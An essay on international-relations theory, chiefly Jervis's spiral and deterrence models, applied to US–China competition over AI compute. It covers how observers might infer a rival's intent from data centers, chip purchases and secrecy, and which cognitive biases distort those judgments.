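# Misperception and the spiral model in US–China AI competition

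## The spiral model and the deterrence model

In international relations, the spiral model describes how two states that each want only to be safe can frighten one another into an arms race or a war. In the deterrence model, which is usually contrasted with it, one state is an aggressor and the danger lies in giving way to it. Political scientists developed both models with armies, fleets and nuclear missiles in mind. The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), and officials on each side have to judge what the other's moves mean, often from limited evidence.

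Suppose one government announces an AI data center that will draw two gigawatts of electricity. It may be afraid of falling behind, perhaps because its rival has also been building, or it may want a lead large enough to dictate terms to everyone else. The announcement could be the same in either case. The rival can match the project, try to cut off the supply of chips, or hold back and propose talks. Which response is sensible depends on the first government's motive, which the rival has to guess, and a response that would calm a frightened government could encourage an ambitious one.

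### Compute and who owns it

Such a site matters because of the chips inside it. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialized chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI models. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, named after a chip made by the American firm Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI, one of the largest American developers, had about 1.7 million in 2025, running on 1.9 gigawatts. The imagined data center would therefore have roughly as much compute as OpenAI had in total that year.

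American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone has about a quarter of the world total. Figures for China are rougher. The Economist's *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) cites an estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve data, puts the United States at about 75% of frontier AI compute and China at 15%, one-fifth of the American share. Applied to Stanford's world total, the bank's shares give the United States about 13 million H100-equivalents and China 2.6 million, while The Economist's ratio would give China a little under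 2 million. At the present rate of growth these totals will be out of date within months, but the ratio will probably stay accurate longer. Outsiders have to infer much of this, and the database behind Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* relies on customs records and domestic production data.

Companies, mostly in the private sector, build AI in both countries. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their Chinese counterparts include the e-commerce group Alibaba, the equipment maker Huawei, which also makes AI chips, and several younger laboratories. An announcement like the one above would therefore more often come from a firm with customers, and a foreign official reading it has to guess the firm's plans as well as its government's. Much of the hardware is used for ordinary commercial work. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving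 users in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz explained in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) why a state's precautions worry other states it has no wish to attack. He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on."

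The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he observed that people in the middle of a fight see only the enemy's sins, while historians writing much later often find that each side was half right and that an underlying predicament had brought them into conflict. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008) recounts that Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming their mutual suspicion, and that Herz disagreed.

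Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) supplied the now common definition of the security dilemma as a situation in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Jervis contrasted this with domestic life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. Britain, for example, needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever British ministers intended.

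Jervis argues that how severe the security dilemma is depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar of defense, each response is smaller than the buildup that prompted it, and the race settles down. If it needs more than a dollar, the responses grow. When the difference between defensive and offensive weapons is visible, a peaceful state can arm without alarming anyone. This is hard with compute, since the same chips can run a shopping assistant or a hacking tool.

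### Two models of how conflict starts

Jervis set out the two models in the third chapter of his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Both depend on misperception, which is a belief about a rival's intentions or capabilities that the available evidence does not justify, or that later proves wrong. A belief can be accurate without being justified. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart of the British Foreign Office concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was right, but Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, doubted that Vansittart had reasoned better, or from more evidence, than colleagues who disagreed.

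In the spiral model, which Jervis associates with the First World War, both states want security and their differences are small enough to resolve. Each mistakes the other's precautions for a threat to its vital interests. Each reinforces this mistake by wrongly assuming that the other knows it to be peaceful, and therefore that any objection to its arms must come from a guilty conscience. Soviet leaders had at least some reason to see the new NATO treaty as a threat, but in 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, told the Senate that it was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation that took it personally should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

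MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on Jervis's chapter, describes how punishment leads to conflict in the spiral model. One side uses threats or sanctions, expecting better behavior. The other side, angry or frightened, widens its aims or becomes readier to use force. The first side concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. The advice based on this model is to conciliate.

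If the builder of the data center was only afraid of falling behind, the rival is wrong to see the project as a bid for dominance. The rival nevertheless blocks the sale of chips and begins a larger site of its own. To the builder, this looks like proof that the rival means to hold it down. The rival's firmness was meant to check hostility but has produced it, and the builder invests heavily in its own chips and stops publishing its plans. The rival then takes the secrecy as confirmation that the builder seeks dominance.

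In the deterrence model, which Jervis ties to the Second World War, one state is a real aggressor. The other state wants to preserve the status quo, mistakes the aggressor for a country with limited grievances, and makes concessions to satisfy it. The aggressor believes that its threats won those concessions and makes more threats. When the other state finally decides to resist, the aggressor no longer believes its warnings and takes a step that starts a war. Each side misperceives the other, and the model implies that the state facing an aggressor should stand firm from the beginning.

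British policy in the 1930s shows how applying the spiral model can do harm in a case that fits the deterrence model. Jervis argues that the British tended to think Hitler wanted only to redress limited, legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War began. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo. Hitler's error was narrower than the story of appeasement usually suggests. Jervis points out in *Deterrence and Perception* that Hitler foresaw the British and French going to war over Poland in September 1939. What he doubted was that they would keep fighting after its defeat. Many Japanese leaders likewise expected the United States to respond to Pearl Harbor with a limited war and then settle. A state that wants to deter therefore has to convey how long it would fight as well as whether it would fight at all.

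If the builder of the data center does want dominance, a rival that pauses its own construction as a gesture of goodwill makes things worse. The builder gains several months. It also learns that large announcements produce pauses, and it will discount the threat the rival makes once it loses patience.

According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, sometimes either approach works and sometimes neither does. The choice is critical when one approach would help and the other would do harm. Jervis therefore sees the heated argument between the two camps as mainly a disagreement about what a particular state wants, and only secondarily as a clash of theories. He thinks a government that cannot determine what the other state wants should look for a policy that combines threats with reassurance and will not fail disastrously if its guess is wrong. He adds that neither officials nor scholars have fully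 worked out how to do this.

An observer also cannot tell from escalation alone which model applies. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and Pearl Harbor, and misperceptions were common along the way. But Japan preferred to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than accept that dominance. On Jervis's reading, the threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. He acknowledges that even the two wars behind the models fit them loosely. Britain and France would have had to fight Hitler even if they had understood him, and it remains uncertain whether Britain misjudged Germany before 1914. Later in life, he extended this doubt to the Cold War, arguing that the security dilemma did not cause it. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin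 recalls his astonishment at finding that Jervis, of all people, had argued this.

### Spirals in which nobody is mistaken

Two states can also escalate while seeing each other accurately. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and he divides spirals into tragedies and blunders. In a tragedy, a state knows that its arms will threaten its neighbor and probably provoke a hostile reply. It would avoid this if it could, but it sees no other way to be safe, and the neighbor responds with hostility as expected.

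Van Evera traces blunders to two sources. Some governments believe that others generally give in to threats, and when a threat fails they conclude that it was too weak. His examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II and the American general Curtis LeMay. Other governments do not understand what their rival has at stake. In 1950 the United States failed to see that China had a vital interest in keeping American troops away from the Yalu, the river on its border with Korea. When China intervened, American leaders attributed the intervention to unremitting Chinese hostility.

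Van Evera reserves the term "spiral model" for the blunders and calls the tragedies security-dilemma conflicts. The distinction matters in practice because understanding the rival better can stop a blunder but does little to stop a tragedy. The two overlap, however. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, which makes sense because there would be very little basis for misperception if a precaution endangered nobody.

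Jervis gives several reasons why a state might arm against a rival it knows to be peaceful. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content today may be dissatisfied in ten years. Geography can also leave a state no way to protect itself without threatening others. Germany before 1914 lay between France and Russia and could not hold off both, so even without ambitions it would almost have had to plan to defeat one of them quickly, and an army able to do that endangered both.

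After the United States took the Philippines, neither it nor Japan could protect its Pacific territory without weakening the other's defenses. The Washington Naval Conference agreements of 1922 eased that problem for a time. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which left Japan strong in its home waters and weak beyond them. The bargain limited what each navy could do without requiring either government to improve its opinion of the other.

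### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Two games make the difference between these situations precise. In the stag hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, hunters who cooperate will catch a stag. If one chases a rabbit instead, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so the only reason to defect is fear that someone else will. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so greed is also a reason to defect.

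The table restates both games for two states that can either race to build AI or hold back. Each state prefers outcomes with higher numbers.

| Outcome for one state | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 1 | 1 |

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the order of the top two outcomes, but the effect is large. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so a state should hold back whenever *p* is above one half. Its choice depends on its estimate of *p*, and a mistaken estimate can produce a race that both sides would have preferred to avoid. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth one point more whatever *p* is, so if the two play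 only once, a state does better by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. Indefinite repetition changes this, because each side then has continued cooperation to lose. Jervis adds that inspections help, as does breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little damage.

If both sides came to see an all-out race as the worst outcome, for instance because they expected to lose control of the technology, the game would become Chicken. Each would then have a reason to stand firm and wait for the other to give way.

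Jervis argues that the security dilemma is driven most strongly by the outcome in the bottom row, where one side holds back and the other does not. If the payoff for that outcome is −7 instead of 1, a player in the stag hunt must be more than 90% sure that the other will hold back before doing so makes sense. A state with a wide margin of safety can wait to see what the other does. Americans who opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb thought their country could survive a Russian lead, while the program's advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain."

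By the same reasoning, a several-fold advantage in compute should let Washington stay calm about one Chinese data center, though Beijing has more reason to worry about an American one. This holds only if American leaders think they could recover from falling behind. Some may instead believe that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. For them, the number in the bottom row is very low, and almost no assurance from China would be enough.

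## What a data center or a chip purchase reveals about intent

In the stag hunt, a state's best move depends on how likely its rival is to hold back, which it has to estimate from what it can see of the rival's AI program. Game theorists call a player's hidden motives its type. The rival may be security-seeking, which means it builds AI because it is afraid, or dominance-seeking, which means it builds AI to gain control over others. Most large investments in AI are ambiguous, because a state of either type would plausibly make them.

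A missile silo is easier to interpret than an AI system because it has one purpose, stays in one place and shows up in satellite photographs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of its capabilities are frequently wrong. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. This breadth of use makes AI a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications, so owning it is weak evidence of what the owner wants it for.

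### What an outsider can see

A large data center is difficult to hide from anyone who can buy satellite images. Analysts at Epoch AI use the cooling equipment visible around a site to estimate how much power the chips draw. According to its *Methodology*, they also read the permits that companies file with local authorities, and sometimes use drone video and thermal images to determine when a site began operating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as a useful independent check, because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone.

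With these methods, outsiders can estimate the power and cost of a site in a country with open planning records and still be unsure which part of a company is using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a database entry updated in September 2026, puts the Nebraska site at 237 megawatts, about 199,000 H100-equivalents and $9 billion, and lists four kinds of Google chip. Google owns the chips. The entry names Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user, but marks this "speculative".

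Power is also an imperfect guide to compute. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site's power to rise by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028 while its compute more than quadruples, because newer chips do more work per watt. A rival that tracked only the site's power would miss most of the growth. Smaller sites are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount because the data lack many Chinese facilities. A utility can see a load of that size but cannot tell from size alone whether it comes from AI. Below 10 megawatts, large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses also draw power continuously.

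Customs records and company accounts give a rough idea of chip orders. An order shows how much compute a buyer will have, but not where it will install the chips, who will rent time on them, or why it wants them now. A company that expects an export ban has a reason to stockpile whether its government is frightened or ambitious. Published models are the easiest to examine because anyone can test them, but their developers may be able to do more than the tests show.

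### What stays hidden

From outside, nobody can tell whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI notes that developers may use the same data centers to experiment, train models and deploy them. But training gives the chips' power draw a regular rhythm, because they alternate about once a second between a burst of calculation and a pause to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe clamped around the chips' power cables separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. It concludes that an operator could hide this rhythm from an independent meter only at considerable cost. But someone has to install the meter, because satellites cannot measure the rhythm.

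Military use is just as hard to see. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Its operators could switch between these uses without any new construction.

Algorithmic progress leaves no physical trace. A more efficient training method gets more capability from the same amount of compute, and Daley adds that models which reason at length before answering can gain abilities without a new training run. Two sites of the same size could therefore produce models of very different ability, and the better model may never be released.

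A state may also have sites that no outsider has found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state might be able to power such a site in secret. Methods of detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other structures. Chip performance per watt has also been improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and at that rate the same compute would need roughly a quarter of the power after three years. A government that suspects its rival of hiding part of its program therefore cannot rule this out just because photographs show no data center.

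### Telling offensive arms from defensive ones

In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that a visible difference between defensive and offensive arms would calm neighbors and also let states that accept the status quo recognize one another. These states would get warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first acquire offensive weapons, and they could agree to ban the weapons most useful for attacking.

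Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars disagreed about whether anyone could draw a line between offensive and defensive weapons. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon's category depended on "which end of it you are looking at." John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, answered that practical people could recognize clear cases on either side even without a fine line. Jervis leaned toward Simon's view. He defined a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out of one's territory but cannot enter the enemy's. Fortifications are the best example, and short range is a partial sign. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

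Even so, aggressors also need defenses. Like France, Hitler's Germany built a line of forts, and in 1936 his Foreign Minister predicted that once the German forts were finished, the countries of Central Europe would realize France could not enter Germany and would change their foreign policies. A state with no ambition to expand may also want offensive arms, to retake lost ground or to keep a promise to an ally.

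Jervis thought it very hard to infer intentions from land-based nuclear missiles. The same missile could destroy cities in retaliation or strike first at the other side's missiles, and a cautious state might want a great many just as insurance. Submarine-launched missiles caused less trouble because one side's submarines did not threaten the other's. AI compute is more like the land-based missile, because a state that wants insurance against falling behind and a state that wants to get far ahead would both buy as many chips as they could.

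### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) applies Jervis's idea about attack and defense to military and civilian uses, with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether military and civilian versions follow the same development path, how users deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the technology has spread within the armed forces and the civilian economy.

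Arms control is harder when distinguishability is low, because states need closer inspection to catch cheating, and when integration is high, because inspectors are likely to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, dividing some by period to give 29 cases. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
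| High distinguishability | Long-range missiles after 1970: the superpowers agreed limits, at first without on-site inspections | Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each state's own intelligence |
| Low distinguishability | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: repeated talks failed |

The histories of rockets and satellites are the most persuasive evidence, because the technologies changed while the American and Soviet governments remained rivals. In 1964, their negotiators failed to agree on a freeze on missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger. American intelligence could tell them apart, so Washington stopped asking for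 inspections.

The purpose of satellites, by contrast, became harder to identify. American analysts had little trouble with early ones, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way to let the Soviets verify this. In June 1979 the two governments signed the SALT II treaty on missiles, but they made little progress on satellites.

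Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the bottom right of the table, which they call the dead zone. Any difference between military and civilian AI would lie deep in the code, and inspecting it could expose secrets across the economy. They suggest that states might do better to limit what others do with AI than what they possess. However, they are extrapolating from a study of weapons and the vehicles that carry them, which had only five cases in the dead zone and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. Daley puts compute somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. Outsiders can find a cluster of chips because it is a large industrial installation, but like a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, it has mixed uses.

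When offensive and defensive capabilities are hard to tell apart, a state struggles to judge its rival's intent, because a peaceful rival cannot easily show that it is peaceful and an aggressive one can easily pretend to be.

### Companies, the state and the army

The same technology alarms American officials more in some countries than in others. Taiwan has long dominated advanced chip production without troubling Washington much. Kot (2025) argues from this, in the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, that distinguishability also depends on who holds the technology. The features of a country that matter most are how far private companies answer to the state and how closely civilian and military industry work together. Where both ties are strong, a foreign government has less reason to believe that chips sold to a retailer will stay there.

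Kot tests this by process tracing, which means following one case over time to see whether the supposed cause led to the result by the expected steps. The case is American export controls on China since the 1990s, and Kot uses their strictness to measure how threatening American officials found Chinese technology. In the 1990s China was expanding its private sector, and Washington tried to separate civilian from military buyers. Rules introduced in 1996 let a Chinese civilian buyer import a computer rated at up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a license, while the limit for a military buyer was 2,000 million.

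This policy became harder to sustain as Xi Jinping's government tightened its hold on business and promoted military-civil fusion, a strategy for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. Kot counted Chinese organizations on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. The number listed for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. These listings made up about two-thirds of the Chinese additions in that period. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to all buyers in China.

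These counts record what American officials believed, which may differ from what the companies were doing. The phone maker Xiaomi and the sensor maker Hesai used legal pressure to get the Pentagon to remove them from a separate list of Chinese military companies. Kot reports that some analysts think the Pentagon had evidence for the listings but did not want to risk revealing intelligence in court. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is true, so the removals do not show that the listings were mistaken.

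Kot acknowledges that a single case, studied mainly through English sources, cannot support a general theory, and that the thesis omits China's view of the United States. General hostility toward China could also have produced both the export controls and the belief that Chinese firms are inseparable from the army. Testing whether the belief itself led to the controls would require two periods with equal hostility but a different degree of separation between firms and the army, and Kot doubts that they exist. Kot also cites research that finds public and private institutions more deeply mixed in American defense innovation than in China's. If that is correct, Chinese officials have similar grounds for treating an American company's data center as a military asset.

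American suspicion may still be justified. If Chinese firms would hand over technology when the army asked for it, officials are right to count those firms' chips as potential military resources. But officials can't infer aggressive intent from that capability, because a frightened government would also want its army to have AI.

### How far one data center should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a belief should change. The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability given to an explanation before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if one explanation is true than if the other is. In terms of odds, the rule is:

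new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.3 to the rival seeking dominance. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A dominance-seeking rival would carry out a large build with probability 0.9. A security-seeking one would do so with probability 0.8, since it also fears falling behind and its companies have customers to serve. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Seeing the build raises the odds to 0.48, a probability of about 0.33. Three independent builds would raise the probability to 0.38, and it would take eight to raise it above one half.

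A second observer wrongly puts the probability that a security-seeking state would build at only 0.3, a kind of error with several known psychological causes. That makes the ratio 3, and the same three sites now bring this observer to near certainty. The table also includes an observer who starts out suspicious but has the probabilities right.

| Prior belief that the rival seeks dominance | Assumed chance that a security-seeking rival builds | Belief after one build | Belief after three builds |
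|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The first two observers started with the same belief, saw the same buildings and did the arithmetic correctly. They disagree only about how often a frightened state builds. The third has no reason to relax, because the evidence is too weak to show whether the rival is dangerous or harmless. Someone who reached 0.7 from the rival's conduct elsewhere will stay near 0.7.

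The calculation assumes that each site is separate evidence. If one government plan or one surge in demand led to all three sites, the second and third add little evidence beyond the first.

With these numbers, a decision not to build would be more informative than a decision to build. A dominance-seeking state would refrain with probability 0.1 and a security-seeking one with probability 0.2, so the first observer's belief that the rival seeks dominance would fall from 0.30 to about 0.18. But the observer would have to be confident that the rival was not building elsewhere.

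All of this may be irrelevant to a state that sees falling behind as a catastrophe. In the harsher version of the stag hunt, such a state had to be more than 90% sure that its rival would hold back. If a dominance-seeking rival never holds back, an observer who starts at 0.3 is below that threshold before seeing any data center.

### Details that would carry more information

An observer should look for features that a frightened state would rarely produce. Governments have long reasoned this way. Jervis notes that a new railway alarms neighboring states more if it has no commercial value. In January 1939, Mussolini told British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the additional arms were for.

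Military ownership of a data center or chips does not by itself show aggressive intent. Armies need computers to manage supplies, translate and defend their own networks, and a government that fears attack will want its forces to have AI. Civilian ownership is not very reassuring if the owner answers to the state.

Secrecy can mean that a plan depends on surprise, but it can also mean that a company is guarding its methods from competitors, or that a government expects spies, sabotage or further export controls. A state whose rival has already cut off its chip supply has more reason than most to hide how many chips it has left.

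A hardened data center, such as one inside a mountain, suggests that a state is preparing for war. But fortification is also the standard example of a defensive measure, and a state that expects an attack on its data centers would want to bury them. Intent is even harder to judge if the two sides rely on deterrence. Jervis pointed out that in the nuclear case, protecting one's own cities can be threatening, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack. Hatz describes a proposal for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each side refrains from seeking dominance because the other could attack its AI infrastructure. Under that arrangement, burying a data center could look like an attempt to escape deterrence.

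Spending far beyond commercial demand can be a sign that someone expects a return other than profit, but investors also misjudge markets, companies build ahead of the customers they hope for, and governments subsidize industries to create jobs or to depend less on foreign suppliers. Nobody knows what the demand for AI will be in five years, so any estimate of how far spending exceeds it is also a guess.

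These explanations weaken the evidence but don't always make it worthless. Suppose a dominance-seeking state would bury a large site with probability 0.2 and a security-seeking one with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 4, so seeing one such site raises the first observer's belief that the state seeks dominance from 0.3 to 0.63, more than eight ordinary builds would. If fear raised the security-seeking state's probability to 0.15, the belief would rise only to 0.36. These figures are illustrative, and officials would have to estimate the real ones from very few cases.

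### Announced and completed capacity

An observer needs to know how much a rival is building to judge whether it is spending beyond demand, and announcements are a poor guide. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (October 2026) bases its figure on an analysis of thousands of planned facilities. In Texas, requests to connect to the grid are more than five times the state's existing electricity supply, though some applicants are weighing several sites and may need only one. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, July 2026) reported that as much as half of that year's planned capacity could be late.

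In April 2026, Stargate, a $500 billion project involving OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, had only a small fraction of its planned capacity in operation. *OpenAI Stargate* (Stewart and Cottier, 2026) projected that month that the project's American sites would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. At the time of the projection, 0.3 gigawatts were operating and six more sites were under construction.

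If the 35% estimate is right, a rival that took American announcements at face value would expect nearly three times as much capacity as developers will complete. If the rival then built enough to match the announcements, Americans would see a real surplus and could reasonably question its purpose.

Ignoring announcements would also be a mistake. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring Despite Some Bumps* confirms the reports of delays and cancellations but finds that new construction is still rising fast. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a rival that waited for a site to open would lose much of its time to respond. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing separately from the first sign of operation. Clearing land costs money and a press release costs almost nothing,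 so land clearing is a better guide to what a developer will finish. It doesn't reveal a state's motive, though, because a state acting out of fear would clear land too.

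## Biases in judging a rival's motives

An observer who underestimates how often frightened states build large data centers will take a few such sites as proof of ambition. Psychologists and political scientists have described several biases that could cause this mistake, and each implies a different error about a rival's AI program. Some of these biases are better supported by evidence than others. Some theorists think much of the distrust between states needs no psychological explanation, because a careful reasoner with the same poor information would be distrustful too.

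### Attribution error

Attribution error means explaining someone's behavior by their character or intent while neglecting the pressures of their situation. The psychologist Lee Ross called it the fundamental attribution error, and the Quincy Institute's *The Geopolitics of Empathy* applies his idea to relations between states. Gilbert, reviewing the research, sets out the rule that an observer should not infer a disposition from behavior that an outside force was strong enough to produce. An American official who commits the error breaks this rule, treating a Chinese company's stockpile of chips as a sign of what Beijing wants even when fear of an export ban is enough to explain it.

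Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, demonstrated the error with 51 students at Duke University. Each student read an essay of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly an answer from a political science exam. Some learned that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that the exam question had assigned it. They estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (extremely anti-Castro) to 70 (extremely pro-Castro). If the question assigned the side, the side is almost no evidence of the writer's attitude, so the estimates in the bottom row of the table should be nearly equal.

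| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Learning that the writer had no choice halved the difference between readers' estimates of pro- and anti-Castro writers' attitudes but did not remove it. To check whether some students had been inattentive, Jones and Harris ran a second experiment with 97 students, presenting the essays as drafts for a college debate. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the writer's freedom at only 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they had understood the constraint. Their estimates of the writer's attitude still differed by 17.6 points from those of students who read the assigned anti-Castro speech. Having some students first write a speech on an assigned side made no systematic difference. A third experiment,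 with recorded speeches for and against racial segregation, gave the same pattern.

Part of the remaining difference may be reasonable. Jones and Harris pointed out that a competent pro-Castro essay suggests its writer knows pro-Castro arguments, which is weak evidence of sympathy. They still concluded that people give constraints less weight than they rationally should.

The evidence is much weaker for a related idea, the actor–observer asymmetry. In the early 1970s Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own behavior by their circumstances and other people's by their character, which would explain why each government calls its own arms defensive and its rival's aggressive. When Bertram Malle pooled 173 published studies in a 2006 meta-analysis, he found an average effect close to zero, and correcting for journals' preference for positive results brought it to zero.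 His finding does not undermine the Castro experiment, because Jones and Harris compared readers who knew different things about the same essay and never asked the writers to explain themselves. But it is a reason not to assume that governments are always more forgiving of their own conduct than of a rival's.

Most of this research used American students. *Possible Explanations*, a set of teaching notes from Carleton College, reports that psychologists have replicated the Castro effect for more than 30 years, but raises the question of whether it is peculiarly Western. Abbe's US Army War College monograph *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026) reviews the cross-cultural work and finds that East Asian observers draw on a broader range of explanations for what others do. The difference may be one of degree. Incheol Choi and Nisbett (1998) found that Korean students also made the error, but less than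 Americans did after both had experienced the writer's situation themselves. If this carries over to governments, Chinese officials should be somewhat quicker to notice the commercial and electoral pressures behind an American decision, though they could still judge Washington hostile.

### Assuming that one's own peaceful intent is obvious

In the spiral model, each government assumes that its rival knows it is peaceful. If American officials regard a chip restriction as a narrow measure against military use and assume that Beijing sees it the same way, they will have trouble explaining an angry Chinese response except as a sign of ambition. Chinese officials who regard their chip industry only as insurance could misread American alarm in the same way.

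On a visit to the Soviet Union, the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner found that people there held a distorted picture of America that closely resembled the American picture of them. Abbe sees a similar mirror image now, with Washington and Beijing each describing the other as expansionist and escalatory. National pride explains less of this than one might expect. Using surveys of elites and the public in both countries, Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported large gaps in how Americans and Chinese saw each side's basic traits, but people who thought their own nation exceptional did not necessarily denigrate the other.

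Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, used parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to test an obvious remedy, asking people to imagine the other side's point of view. In both publics, they found the thinking behind the security dilemma, in which people regard their own country's actions as defensive and do not realize how those actions look to the other side. It was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents. Perspective-taking changed people's policy preferences, but often toward escalation. The researchers conclude that it can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat.

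Imagining a rival's perspective can backfire because it helps people see what the rival probably feels, but their earlier beliefs determine how they respond. An American who imagines a Chinese leader reading the latest chip controls might conclude that the leader is frightened and needs reassurance. Another might conclude that the leader will now build AI no matter what, and that the United States should build faster.

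The average effect is also in some doubt. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalyzes survey and experimental data from both countries with the South China Sea dispute in mind, and reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. Very little of the reduction came from changes in how people saw the security dilemma, and nationalism predicted hawkish views much more consistently. The two results may not conflict, because perspective-taking could reduce support for escalation on average while increasing it among people who feel threatened.

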